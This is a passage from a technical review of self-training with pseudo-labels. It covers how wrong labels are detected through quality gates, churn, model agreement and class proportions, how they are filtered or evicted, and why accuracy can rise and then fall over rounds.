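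The gate applies the same procedure to validation scans with true labels. Counting all organs together, at least 85% of the accepted organ voxels must be correct on CT scans, and at least 80% on MRI. There must also be at least 1.5 useful labels for every harmful one. A label is useful if it is right where the third network is wrong, and harmful if it is wrong where that network is right. If CT fails, self-training doesn't start. If only MRI fails, the method drops the unlabelled MRI scans. It also drops the pseudo-labels for any organ with a precision below 75%, whatever the overall result.

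The ratio of useful to harmful labels shows whether the accepted labels are more accurate than the network they are supposed to improve, which precision alone does not show. A ratio below 1 means that they are less accurate. Suppose 10,000 accepted labels include 300 wrong ones, for a precision of 97%. If 150 labels are useful and 195 are harmful, the ratio is 0.77, and the third network is wrong on 255 of the same voxels, fewer than the 300 errors in the labels.

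Something similar happened on Synapse, a set of 30 CT scans. Precision was at least 97% for all three pairs of networks, but their ratios were 0.77, 7.09 and 10.04. Rahman and colleagues trained the first pair's student even though the ratio was below the threshold of 1.5, and it was the weakest of the three, with a Dice score of 76.72 against 76.94 and 77.73. This is weak evidence for the threshold, because the next student scored only 0.22 points higher and the first still beat the average of 74.23 for networks trained on labelled scans alone.

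The gate needs four labelled validation scans on Synapse, as many as the method uses for training. With so few scans, a borderline organ can easily fall on the wrong side of its threshold, which has a large effect on the results. An earlier configuration of the gate rejected the gallbladder's labels, and the average score across all organs was 73.67, compared with 77.13 under the final configuration.

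A completely missed organ can also go unnoticed, because its voxels are labelled "background", which the precision figure doesn't count. If the third network misses the organ too, those labels count as neither useful nor harmful. Yet when Rahman and colleagues deliberately relabelled the gallbladder as background in the pseudo-labels for AMOS, a larger collection of scans, the student's score on that organ fell from 36.5 to 1.0.

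### Labels that change between rounds

Label churn is the share of examples whose predicted label changed since the previous round. It estimates how stable the model's predictions are, and measuring it takes almost no extra computation because the predictions already exist.

Stable labels tend to be more accurate. *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch* (2026) adapted CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to new image collections. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, 97.6% of the pseudo-labels in the least stable group were wrong, compared with 7.8% in the most stable group. Stability also helped distinguish right from wrong labels among high-confidence examples, where 93.13% of the stable labels were right but only 70.55% of the unstable ones were. About 7% of the confident, stable labels were therefore still wrong. In speech recognition, Berrebbi,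 Collobert and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start*, used changes in pseudo-labels to control which ones stayed in the training set.

Low churn can mean that a model has learned the right pattern or that it has memorised wrong labels. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) trained networks on partly mislabelled data and counted the predictions that changed from one epoch to the next. The count fell while the network learned the general pattern, rose when it started to fit the wrong labels, and fell again once it was memorising them. Their method, Label Wave, selects the model at the first minimum. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, that model scored 81.61%, compared with 79.93% for a model chosen using a held-out 10% of the noisy training data.

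Yuan and colleagues note that Label Wave may not work when there is little noise or when strong safeguards against overfitting prevent the middle phase. The churn they measured rose because wrong labels contradicted what the network had already learned. In self-training, however, a confident wrong pseudo-label matches the prediction of the teacher that produced it, so a similar student may learn it without changing any predictions.

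### Agreement between independently trained models

Two models that make different mistakes will disagree on many of them. Their disagreement rate therefore gives a rough estimate of how many errors there are, but measuring it requires training and running a second model. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much their errors overlap.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both models are wrong as

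$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. They apply it to false statements that both models accept, but it holds for any pair of errors. The table uses two models that separate starlings from blackbirds, each with an error rate of 10%.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Models disagree | Error rate where they agree |
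|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but they disagree less as they share more of their errors. Judged by the disagreement rate alone, the worst case would look like the best. An identity in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) implies that, with two classes, agreement understates a model's accuracy when the model shares fewer than half of the other model's errors and overstates it when the model shares more than half.

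Language models share many errors. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to judge whether statements were true from the internal activity of 15 models. Disagreement between two classifiers exposed only about 40% of the errors made by the more accurate one. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors but hardly changed how often both classifiers accepted the same false statement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against one third by chance, and more accurate models had more similar errors.

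Adding models helps little when they share a bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the number of independent evaluators that would remove as much bias as $k$ correlated ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Twelve evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent evaluators. The random part of their errors averages out, so the panel's verdicts look more reliable than one member's, but they are almost as biased.

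Gun's audit shows the effect on real labels. When all four models labeled a filing as stating a limit, the auditors found one in 138 of 140 sampled filings. When all four labeled a filing as stating no limit, an estimated 5.2% of those filings did state one (interval 2.5% to 9.2%). All 16 omissions found in the main sample came from rules that the models shared, such as which passages they received.

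Contradictions can reveal errors that models share, even without labels. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them, and two models that both do this share an error. Gorbett and colleagues use the rate of such double contradictions as a guaranteed minimum for shared error. This minimum leaves out errors where a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, and a classifier that picks one species per photograph cannot contradict itself in this way at all.

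A fall in agreement between separately started models can also be a warning. *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) proves, for simple linear models, that agreement drops when all the models overfit. This signal depends on the models overfitting in different ways, but a systematic error in shared pseudo-labels pushes them towards the same answer.

### Class proportions

Wrong labels often move examples from one class to another in one direction, which changes the share of each class. *Neural Networks Against (and For) Self-Training* (2024) even defines semantic drift partly by this distortion. If $\pi_k$ is the true share of class $k$ in a collection and $q_k$ its share among the model's labels, the total shift is

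$$\frac12\sum_k|q_k-\pi_k|$$

When the true class proportions are known, comparing them with the proportions the model assigns gives a minimum error rate, because each wrong label moves only one example from one class to another. If a collection is known to contain 30% starlings and 40% blackbirds, but the model labels 28% as starlings and 42% as blackbirds, at least 2% of the labels are wrong. The true error rate may be much higher, since a hundred starlings labelled as blackbirds and a hundred blackbirds labelled as starlings cancel out.

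The calculation is simple, but the true class shares may be hard to obtain. It also works only on labels for the whole collection, because a confidence filter admits easy classes sooner, which can shift the class proportions in the filtered pool even when every label is right.

ExiST uses outside knowledge of this kind, namely that every scan should contain roughly the same organs. If the accepted volume of an organ is less than a quarter of its median volume in the labelled scans, it treats the organ as missed. The student may then label the scan's background voxels as either background or that organ without penalty. This catches some of the confident omissions that the quality gate overlooks, but a surgically removed organ would raise a false alarm.

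The share of positive labels can change even when agreement between models barely does. When Gun changed one shared rule so that limits found in attached debt contracts also counted, the share of filings with a positive label rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for each model, while disagreement between pairs of models changed by at most 0.3 points. Gun could not tell from the shift alone which rule gave the better labels and had to read the sources.

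### Accuracy against noisy labels

When clean held-out labels are unavailable, a team can score its model against labels that contain errors. These errors can make the score too low or too high. In Angluin and Laird's two-class model, random errors in 20% of the labels lower the score of a 90% accurate model to 74%. But if the errors follow a pattern that the model has learned, a model that is only 80% accurate can match every label, right or wrong, and score 100%.

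*Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (Liu, Perantoni and colleagues, 2025) derives how missing labels can lower or raise a model's measured score on satellite images. Each image shows several kinds of land, but its training label names only one. The score is mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks images containing each kind of land above those that don't, averaged over all kinds. Let β be the share of a class's true labels that is missing. If labels are missing at random, the class's score against the incomplete labels (the noisy score) is about (1 − β) times its score against the complete labels (the clean score), so it is a lower bound. If annotators always name the dominant kind of land and the model learns to do the same, the noisy score is about 1/(1 − β) times the clean score, so it is an upper bound. For a class with half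 its labels missing and a clean score of 40%, the noisy score would be about 20% in the first case and 80% in the second.

Both results depend on approximations about what the model learns, and a single run can pass from one case to the other. With dominant labels, the noisy score started below the clean one and ended above it. The team also argues that the two scores peak together late in the early learning phase if the noise stays fixed and the classes have stopped changing relative to one another. In self-training the noise changes, because each round's labels depend on the model. Scoring a student against its teacher's labels is therefore close to the worst case, since a student that copies every mistake gets a perfect score.

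### One error that every model shares

Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs, all now in the pool, contains 3,000 starlings, 200 of them young, and 4,000 blackbirds. The young starlings are mislabeled as blackbirds, and these errors are hard to find because the labels have high confidence, have stayed the same for several rounds, and are given by every independently trained model. Every other label is correct, so the contamination rate is 2%.

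| Measure | Expected result | Does it detect the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 200 labels | About 4 wrong, all young starlings | Yes, with 98% probability |
| Audit of the newest 1,000 labels | 20% wrong if all 200 have just entered, 0% if they entered earlier | Only in the round when they enter |
| Held-out set of 500 from the whole collection | Starling accuracy of about 93% | Yes |
| Held-out set without young starlings | No errors | No |
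| Thresholds of the ExiST gate | Precision of 98% | No, the labels pass |
| Label changes between rounds | None | No |
| Agreement between models | 100% | No |
| Class proportions | 28% starlings instead of 30% | Only if the true share is known precisely |
| Accuracy against the pseudo-labels | 100% | No |

The precision figure includes the errors, but at 98% it is still far above the gate's 85% threshold, so the gate doesn't catch them. The blackbird class also passes its own test, with a precision of 95%. The errors don't affect the ratio of useful to harmful labels, because the comparison network makes the same errors. Arazo and colleagues' measure of certainty on wrong predictions would detect them, but it needs the same true labels.

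Of the measures in the table, only class proportions might detect the error without a true label for any photograph in the pool. But unless the share of starlings is known from another source, such as a bird census, estimating it to within two points takes about 2,000 randomly chosen photographs with true labels, ten times as many as a direct audit needs.

Churn and agreement fail for the same reason. The models could produce exactly the same labels, confidences and patterns of agreement if the 200 birds really were female blackbirds, so no calculation from those outputs can show whether they are. Gun proves a version of this result, as do Gorbett and colleagues, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that identifying a shared error requires an "external anchor" or further assumptions. Gun also fitted a standard statistical model that estimates each labeller's reliability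 from the pattern of agreement. For a filing that all four models had labelled negative, it estimated a less than 0.01% chance of stating a limit, whereas the audit estimate was about 5%.

True labels for a few examples can still help find other errors with less checking. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on known shared errors and used it to rank the statements that two models both accepted. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the top-ranked tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random sample. The detector's ranking was much closer to chance on datasets it had not trained on, so it is better suited to finding more errors of a known kind than to discovering new kinds.

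## Filters that keep wrong labels out or remove them later

True labels for a small sample can reveal errors in a pool, but nobody can check every pseudo-label by hand. Filters check them automatically, either at admission or later through eviction, which removes or changes labels already in the pool.

### How far a filter lowers the batch error

Suppose that a share $q$ of a teacher's predictions is wrong, and that a filter accepts correct predictions with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. (These are not the $a$ and $b$ of the earlier feedback model.) The batch error is then

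$$\frac{qb}{qb+(1-q)a}$$

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, with $q$ = 20%, $a$ = 0.9 and $b$ = 0.3. The filter accepts 720 of the 800 correct predictions and 60 of the 200 wrong ones, so the batch error is 60/780, or 7.7%. If the model later assigns higher confidence to its errors and $b$ rises to 0.8, the filter accepts 160 wrong predictions. The batch error is then 18.2%, only slightly below the 20% error without a filter.

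The filter multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct labels by $b/a$, which is 0.33 in the first case and 0.89 in the second.

Adding another filter helps only if it makes different mistakes. If a second filter with $a$ = 0.9 and $b$ = 0.3 errs independently of the first, the batch error falls from 7.7% to 2.7%. If it accepts everything the first accepted, the error stays at 7.7%. Two filters that both rely on the teacher's confidence are likely to be close to this second case. A good filter therefore needs a source of information that does not share the model's errors. For the young starling, that could be a sound recording, but not a prediction from a similar network.

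### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

A fixed confidence threshold has no such information, so $b$ rises as the teacher grows surer of its errors. A fixed threshold also treats all classes alike, although a model is usually more confident about some than others. Adaptive thresholds address this difference.

*SST* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate threshold for each class at the start of every round. The threshold is 0.8 times the average of the class's predicted probabilities above 0.5. If those probabilities average 0.95 for blackbirds and 0.70 for starlings, the thresholds are 0.76 and 0.56. A starling prediction at 0.60 then enters the pool, while a blackbird prediction at 0.70 does not.

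The team tested this on ImageNet with labels for only 1% of the training images. In each round, they rebuilt the pool from the seed set and the newly admitted images. The last two columns of the table are estimates that assume the model was as accurate on the unlabelled images as on the validation images.

| Rounds completed | Model accuracy | Images admitted | Accuracy of admitted labels | Correct predictions accepted ($a$) | Wrong predictions accepted ($b$) |
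|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 89.5% | 59% | 10% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 70.4% | 82.6% | 88% | 36% |
| 2 | 68.6% | 79.6% | 80.2% | 93% | 50% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 85.5% | 78.5% | 96% | 61% |
| 6 | 70.4% | 88.0% | 77.7% | 97% | 66% |

The batch error more than doubled, from 10.5% to 22.3%, yet the model improved by 10 points. Correct pseudo-labels grew from about 35% to 68% of the unlabelled images, and wrong ones grew from 4% to 20%. The model's gains shrank quickly, from 6.0 points in the first round to 0.1 in the last.

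Both $a$ and $b$ rose, which could mean that the filter became more lenient, so the rise in $b$ does not prove that errors became harder to recognise. With these settings, no class can have a threshold above 0.8, so if the model grows more confident about everything, nearly all its predictions will pass the filter.

Adaptive thresholds gave higher final accuracy than fixed thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, but the comparison did not include a threshold as strict as FixMatch's 0.95. The adaptive method also did badly when the first model had very few labeled examples to learn from. On a dataset of photographed house numbers with four labels per digit, its error rate was 29.4%, compared with 3.4% for FixMatch, although the two used different networks.

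An adaptive threshold still relies on the model's own confidence, so a young starling that the model labels a blackbird with probability 0.96 passes it in every round.

### Checking a label against its neighbours

Another option is to compare each pseudo-label with the labels of similar examples. In each round of *SETRED* (Li and Zhou, 2005), a classifier picks its most confident predictions, and a statistical test then discards those that differ too often from their neighbours' labels.

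The algorithm first draws a graph of the labelled and newly labelled examples. It connects two examples $u$ and $v$ if no third example $z$ is closer to both of them than they are to each other:

$$d(u,v)\le\max[d(u,z),\,d(v,z)]\quad\text{for every other } z$$

An edge between examples with different labels is a cut edge. For each new example $i$, the algorithm adds up the weights of its cut edges:

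$$J_i=\sum_{j} w_{ij}I_{ij}$$

Here the sum runs over the neighbours of $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of an edge, and $I_{ij}$ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. The test compares $J_i$ with its expected value if labels had been handed out at random. If a share $p$ of examples has the same label as $i$, the mean and variance under that assumption are

$$\mu_i=(1-p)\sum_j w_{ij},\qquad \sigma_i^2=p(1-p)\sum_j w_{ij}^2$$

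The label enters the pool only if $J_i$ falls in the lowest 10% of this distribution.

Suppose a photograph labelled blackbird has ten neighbours with equal weights, and 40% of all labels are blackbird. Random labels would produce six cut edges on average, with a standard deviation of 1.55. The cutoff is about 6 − 1.28 × 1.55 = 4.0, so the photograph passes if no more than four neighbours disagree. A young starling mislabelled as a blackbird would fail among correctly labelled adult starlings, but pass among female blackbirds or other young starlings with the same wrong label. The test therefore catches isolated errors better than clustered ones.

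Li and Zhou tried the algorithm on ten small datasets, with true labels for 10% of the training examples. It had a lower average error than plain self-training on nine of them, and the difference was statistically significant on six. On radar data, plain self-training raised the error from 22.8% to 25.4%, while the filtered version lowered it to 19.7%.

The exception was a hepatitis dataset with 155 patients, about a fifth of them in the smaller class. Plain self-training lowered the error from 18.6% to 15.7%, but adding the filter raised it to 20.8%. Li and Zhou suggest that correct labels in the smaller class failed the test because they had too few neighbours with the same label. The seed set had only about 12 patients, so perhaps two or three came from that class. Each rejection left the next patient in that class with fewer matching neighbours.

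### Choosing the most reliable part of a dataset

The same statistic can rank labels instead of accepting or rejecting them one at a time. In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) calculated $(J_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ for every example and kept the share with the lowest scores. Their labels came from simple rules, such as treating the word "good" as a sign of a positive review. They trained the final model only once, so the experiments test how well the filter selects labels but not how it performs over many rounds.

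Selecting a subset improved average performance in 61 of 70 combinations of dataset, labelling method and model, with a mean gain of 3.65 points. The researchers used examples with true labels to choose how much of the data to keep, and about 100 were enough. Without any, keeping 60% was the best general choice.

These results depend on how the program measures similarity. Lang and colleagues used the internal representations of pre-trained language models, in which texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. On film reviews, training on all the labels gave 78.3% accuracy. Selecting labels with a general-purpose model's representation raised this to 81.9%, and using one from a model already trained to judge sentiment on another dataset raised it to 87.2%. The final classifier started from the same general-purpose model each time, so the extra gain came from the filter's better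 representation.

The team also tried replacing suspicious labels with the majority label among their neighbours, but this mostly didn't help. Where most labels in a group of hard examples are wrong, the majority vote spreads the error. Discarding suspicious examples adds no new mistakes, and Li and Zhou had avoided relabelling for the same reason.

### Trusted neighbours and agreement across rounds

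In SETRED, a wrong pseudo-label can vouch for another one nearby. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Neighborhood-Regularized Self-Training for Learning with Few Labels*, prevent this by comparing each prediction only with the seed set. Their method, NeST, finds the $k$ seed examples most similar to an unlabelled one and calculates

$$D=D_{\text{prediction}}+0.1\,D_{\text{neighbours}}$$

The first term is large when the prediction differs from the neighbours' true labels, and the second is large when those labels differ from one another. A low score means the prediction fits a neighbourhood where the trusted labels agree.

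NeST then combines the scores from successive rounds:

$$\mu_t=0.4\,\mu_{t-1}+0.6\,D_t$$

An example with an earlier average of 1.0 and a new score of 0.2 gets an updated average of 0.52, while one that has scored 0.2 throughout stays at 0.2. The method samples examples randomly, favouring those with low averages, so a prediction that suddenly looks good is less likely to enter than one that has looked good for several rounds.

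With 30 labels per class on four text datasets, NeST made 36.8% fewer pseudo-label errors on average than the best competing method. In a test on predicting the properties of molecules, selecting pseudo-labels by confidence alone did worse (67.9) than training on only the labelled molecules (68.6), while NeST scored 70.5.

Trusted neighbours help only if the seed set contains suitable examples. If it has no young starlings, the closest trusted photographs may all be female blackbirds, which would confirm the error. Averaging over rounds doesn't help in this case because the wrong prediction is the same each time. Performance fell when the number of neighbours, $k$, exceeded 7, because the additional seed examples were too different to be useful.

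### A physical check on particle scans

Measuring the same object again can reveal a model's errors if the model is unlikely to repeat them. *Self-Validated Learning for Particle Separation* uses three scans of each group of crushed quartz particles, which were taken out, shuffled and repacked between scans. A network often merges two touching particles into one. After shuffling, each particle touches different ones, so the same merged shape is unlikely to appear again.

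To check an outline, the program looks in another scan for particles whose volume is within 10% of the outlined particle's. It picks the one whose surface points have the most similar distances from the centre, then rotates the two shapes to find their best overlap. It accepts the outline if the Dice score for that overlap is at least 0.9.

As noted earlier, self-training that accepted every outline collapsed on the small particles. The table compares it with the filtered version round by round. Both versions began with a model trained on about 200 large particles. Each figure is the number of particles that could be matched between scans.

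| Particles and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, no filter | 2,773 | 2,854 | 2,844 |
| Medium, with filter | 2,773 | 2,942 | 2,981 |
| Small, no filter | 19,914 | 6 | 248 |
| Small, with filter | 19,914 | 42,473 | 46,795 |

The quality of the first labels may explain why only the small particles collapsed. The best run in the study eventually matched 3,057 medium and 50,942 small particles. The first model had already found 91% as many medium particles but only 39% as many small ones, so most of the small outlines that entered the unfiltered pool were probably wrong.

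The comparison somewhat favors the filtered version. The filter and the evaluation use the same matching test, and the filtered version keeps every particle it has accepted, so its count cannot fall. The unfiltered version relabels all the medium and small particles in each round. But keeping old particles cannot explain the 22,559 additional small particles that the filtered version found in the second round.

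Errors that occur in every scan still pass the filter. If the network always splits a certain particle into the same two fragments, each fragment has a match and enters the pool. The filter also rejects some good outlines, particularly of thin particles, where a slight error at the edge greatly reduces the overlap. It requires extra scans and a lot of computation. Matching the small particles took 8.8 hours on four graphics processors in the first round.

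### Labels that expire

An admission filter checks a label once, using the model available at the time. Eviction allows the label to be rechecked with later and possibly better models. *STEAM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses eviction when matching drone photographs of buildings with satellite images. The pseudo-label of a drone photograph is the satellite image that seems to show the same place. There is no seed set, and the pool starts empty.

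The pool stores each label with a confidence score and an age. In every round, the current model proposes new matches, and the algorithm updates the pool as follows:

- If the new match has a higher confidence than the stored one, it replaces it.
- If the new match agrees with the stored label, the label's age returns to zero, even if the new confidence is lower.
- If the new match disagrees but has a lower confidence, or if there is no new match, the stored label stays and its age rises by one.
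- When the age reaches a set maximum, the algorithm removes the label.

The age limit matters because confidence scores come from different models. Suppose an early model wrongly matches a photograph to building A with a score of 0.90, and a later model correctly matches it to building B with a score of 0.85. Under the replacement rule alone, the wrong label stays. A maximum age of one round removes it, so the correct match can enter in the next round.

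When Wang and colleagues allowed replacement but not expiry, the pool's accuracy rose above 96%, and the final model ranked the right satellite image first for 93.6% of test photographs. Adding expiry raised these figures to over 99% and 95.3%. The 1.7-point gain in ranking is much larger than the variation between three runs with expiry, which ranged from 95.0% to 95.3%.

The team also varied the maximum age from one to six rounds. With a limit of one round, the pool held about 34,300 labels and was about 99.8% accurate. Longer limits made the pool slightly larger and slightly less accurate, because outdated labels stayed longer, but the model's performance changed little. In this task, having unsupported labels expire therefore mattered more than the exact age limit.

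Expiry removes a wrong label only if the model stops predicting it. If every teacher labels the young starling as a blackbird, each round resets the label's age to zero. The rule also removes correct labels if the current model has low confidence in them.

NeST has a milder form of eviction. Its selected examples accumulate over the rounds, but training ignores any whose pseudo-label the student currently assigns a probability of 0.9 or less. These examples stay in the pool and can be used again if that probability rises above 0.9.

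### Correcting labels with a small trusted set

The relabelling that failed for Lang and colleagues relied only on other uncertain labels. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* instead trains a small network to correct labels, using examples whose true labels are known. The labels it corrects come with the dataset rather than from a model's predictions.

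Training the correcting network requires examples with both a noisy label and a true one, but the trusted examples have only true labels. The method therefore gives the main classifier an extra output that learns to predict the original noisy labels. For a trusted image, this output estimates the label the image would have received in the noisy dataset. The correcting network learns to predict the true label from that estimate and the classifier's internal features. After a warm-up of 40 passes through the data, the method retrains the correcting network and relabels the whole dataset every five passes.

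A single correction can go wrong, so the method blends all the corrections made so far with the original labels:

$$\hat y_{t+1}=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\omega_k\,\bar y_k,\qquad \omega_k\ge0,\quad \sum_k\omega_k=1$$

Here $\bar y_0$ is the original label and $\bar y_k$ is the label from correction $k$. The method chooses the weights that work best on a held-out fifth of the trusted examples. With the best possible weights, the blend has an expected loss no higher than that of any single correction, because it could give that correction all the weight. It can also give a bad new correction a weight of zero. In practice, the guarantee depends on how well the trusted examples represent the rest.

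The blend helps most when there are few trusted examples. On CIFAR-100 with 60% random noise and 1,000 trusted images, accuracy was 43.5% with the blend and 21.5% when the method used only the latest correction. With 5,000 trusted images, the figures were 50.7% and 47.1%.

Correction also helped more when errors followed a pattern. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached during training on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise. The correction method used 5,000 trusted images.

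| Noise | Ordinary training | Closed-loop correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.9% | 50.9% |
| Dependent on the image | 24.1% | 55.1% |

With random noise, ordinary training reached almost the same peak accuracy, but the model then memorised the wrong labels and ended at 26.8%. With image-dependent noise, even its peak was much lower. Two other methods that used trusted images peaked at about 47% on this noise, so much of the advantage over ordinary training probably came simply from having trusted labels.

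A fairly small trusted set may be enough. On Clothing1M, the method scored 78.2% with a tenth of the available verified labels and 80.2% with all of them, while ordinary training scored 69.2%. But the trusted set, like NeST's seed set, must cover the errors that need correcting.

### The cost of strictness

A stricter filter usually produces purer batches, but it also discards more correct labels. We can roughly compare the two effects using the pool-value score from earlier, $N(1-2c)^2$. The table shows different filters applied to 10,000 predictions, 20% of which are wrong.

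| Filter | $a$ | $b$ | Labels admitted | Batch error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 20.0% | 3,600 |
| Moderate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 7,800 | 7.7% | 5,585 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4,200 | 4.8% | 3,438 |
| Moderate, after errors grow confident | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8,800 | 18.2% | 3,564 |

By this measure, the strict filter is worse than no filter, even though it removes 90% of the errors. Tri-training's admission condition can be too strict in the same way. But the score assumes two classes and random errors. If the wrong labels are all on young starlings, the purer batch may be better despite its lower coverage.

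A middle setting also worked best in experiments with real data. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose more slowly and peaked lower when they multiplied the class averages by 1.0 instead of 0.8. With 0.6, accuracy rose faster at first but soon levelled off below the best result.

STEAM shows how a strict rule can conflict with the structure of the data. It accepts a match only if the drone photograph is among the $K$ photographs most similar to the chosen satellite image. The training data had 54 drone photographs but only one satellite image for each of 701 buildings. With $K$ = 1, each satellite image can match only one photograph in a round, so the model can propose at most 701 of the 37,854 possible labels. It ended with fewer than 500, which were over 90% accurate. With $K$ = 50, the pool held about 34,000 labels and reached 99.8% accuracy. The stricter rule presumably gave less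 accurate labels because a model trained on so few matches remained weak.

Confidence filters favour easy examples, and Lang and colleagues warn that their own selection method may too. The same problem affects language models when training selects easy prompts.

A filter can make rare classes rarer even when every label it accepts is correct. Suppose a teacher correctly identifies 900 blackbirds and 100 starlings, and the filter accepts 90% of the blackbirds but only 40% of the starlings. The batch then has 810 blackbirds and 40 starlings, so the share of starlings falls from 10% to 4.7%. A student trained on this batch may be less confident about starlings, so even fewer of them would pass the filter in the next round. The hepatitis experiment appears to have followed this pattern, and the ExiST gate carries a similar risk when it drops an entire organ.

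Setting a separate threshold for each class can recover more of the rare examples, but the class the model is least sure about gets the lower threshold, so its labels are likely to contain more errors. Admitting a fixed number of examples from each class has the same drawback. Balancing the classes better may therefore mean accepting a higher proportion of wrong labels.

### Keeping every label or rebuilding the pool

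Rebuilding the pool in every round can remove wrong labels that a permanent pool would keep. This works quickly for unstable errors but has little effect on systematic ones, which new models tend to repeat. If each new model repeats a wrong label with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the label has a 3% chance of appearing in five rebuilt pools in a row. With a probability of 0.99, the chance is 95%.

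Rebuilding the pool also lets one bad teacher corrupt every label in it. In the particle experiment, the unfiltered version relabelled all the small particles in every round and still collapsed. One round of bad outlines spoiled the next model, which then replaced the remaining good outlines with its own. The filtered version kept its accepted outlines permanently and improved. If a later model had been poor, the outlines from earlier rounds would have stayed in the pool.

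Whether it is safer to make labels permanent or revisable therefore depends on the filter. Permanent labels make sense when an independent check, such as a new scan, has confirmed them. When the filter relies mainly on the model's own predictions, later models should be able to change early labels, because the weakest model produced them.

STEAM's age limits provide the closest direct comparison between rebuilding the pool each round and keeping old labels. With a maximum age of one round, the pool contains only labels the current model has just proposed, except those that contradict a more confident earlier label. This pool, which is nearly a rebuilt one, was more accurate than a pool whose labels could be replaced but never expired. But even the pool without expiry was more than 96% accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence about pools with many entrenched errors.

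Keeping the seed set fixed limits the risk in either case. Zhao and colleagues rebuild the rest of their training data each round but always include the original labelled images. The particle study also kept the validated labels for large particles throughout, but its unfiltered version still collapsed on the small ones because tens of thousands of unchecked outlines outweighed about 200 correct ones.

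## Why accuracy rises before it falls, and when to stop

Self-training can improve a model for a few rounds and then make it worse, even when the pseudo-labels are filtered. Contamination is one possible cause, and Balcan and colleagues showed in a simulation how spreading errors produce a peak in accuracy. But in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) derive a similar curve for a procedure with no growing pool or filter.

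### A linear model that refits its own predictions

Wu and colleagues study linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. The first model learns its weights from *n* examples whose labels contain random noise. Each later round draws *n* new inputs, labels them with the previous model's predictions, and fits new weights to only these pseudo-labels, discarding all earlier labels.

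The model has more weights than examples (*p* weights, with *p* > *n*), so many different sets of weights fit the labels exactly. The procedure picks the smallest set. A batch of *n* inputs covers only *n* of the *p* possible directions, and the smallest solution is zero in all the others. The new weights are therefore

$$\hat\beta_t = P_t\,\hat\beta_{t-1}$$

where $P_t$ keeps the part of the old weights that lies in the directions the new batch covers and deletes the rest. If a batch had at least *p* inputs, it would normally cover every direction, and the student would be an exact copy of its teacher.

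Deleting part of the weights can raise accuracy if the true signal lies along a direction in which the inputs vary widely. Almost every batch covers that direction well, so the signal survives better than the noise that the first model learned. That noise is scattered over all directions, and every new batch misses some of it.

In the simplest version, the inputs have variance *s* along one strong direction and 1 along every other. The true weights lie entirely along the strong direction and have squared length $r^2$. The label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and $\tau = p/n - 1$ measures how far the weights outnumber the examples. The risk is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the noise-free truth on a new input. When *n* and *p* are very large, the risk after round *t* is $B_t + V_t$, with

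$$B_t = r^2 s\left(1-\Bigl(\frac{s}{s+\tau}\Bigr)^{t+1}\right)^2$$

$$V_t = \frac{V_{t-1}}{1+\tau} + \tau r^2\frac{s^{2t+1}}{(s+\tau)^{2(t+1)}},\qquad V_0=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau}+\frac{\tau s r^2}{(s+\tau)^2}$$

The first quantity, $B_t$, is the error from lost signal. Every fit, including the first, multiplies the learned signal by $s/(s+\tau)$, slightly less than 1. Wu and colleagues call this signal forgetting. The second quantity, $V_t$, is the error from noise. Each round divides it by $1+\tau$ and adds a little new error, because no batch captures the strong direction perfectly.

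The table uses *s* = 25, τ = 1 (twice as many weights as examples), and a signal and noise of 1 each.

| Round | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 1.074 |
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.553 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 0.793 | 0.119 | 0.911 |

The noise shrinks by almost half in each of the first rounds, while each fit loses only about 4% of the signal. After round two, little noise remains, but the signal keeps shrinking. By round ten the risk is 3.1, and it eventually approaches 25, the risk of a model that predicts zero for every input.

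The best round to stop at depends on how noisy the first labels were. It is round three when the noise variance is 4, but when the variance is 0.1, even the first round raises the risk from 0.17 to 0.24.

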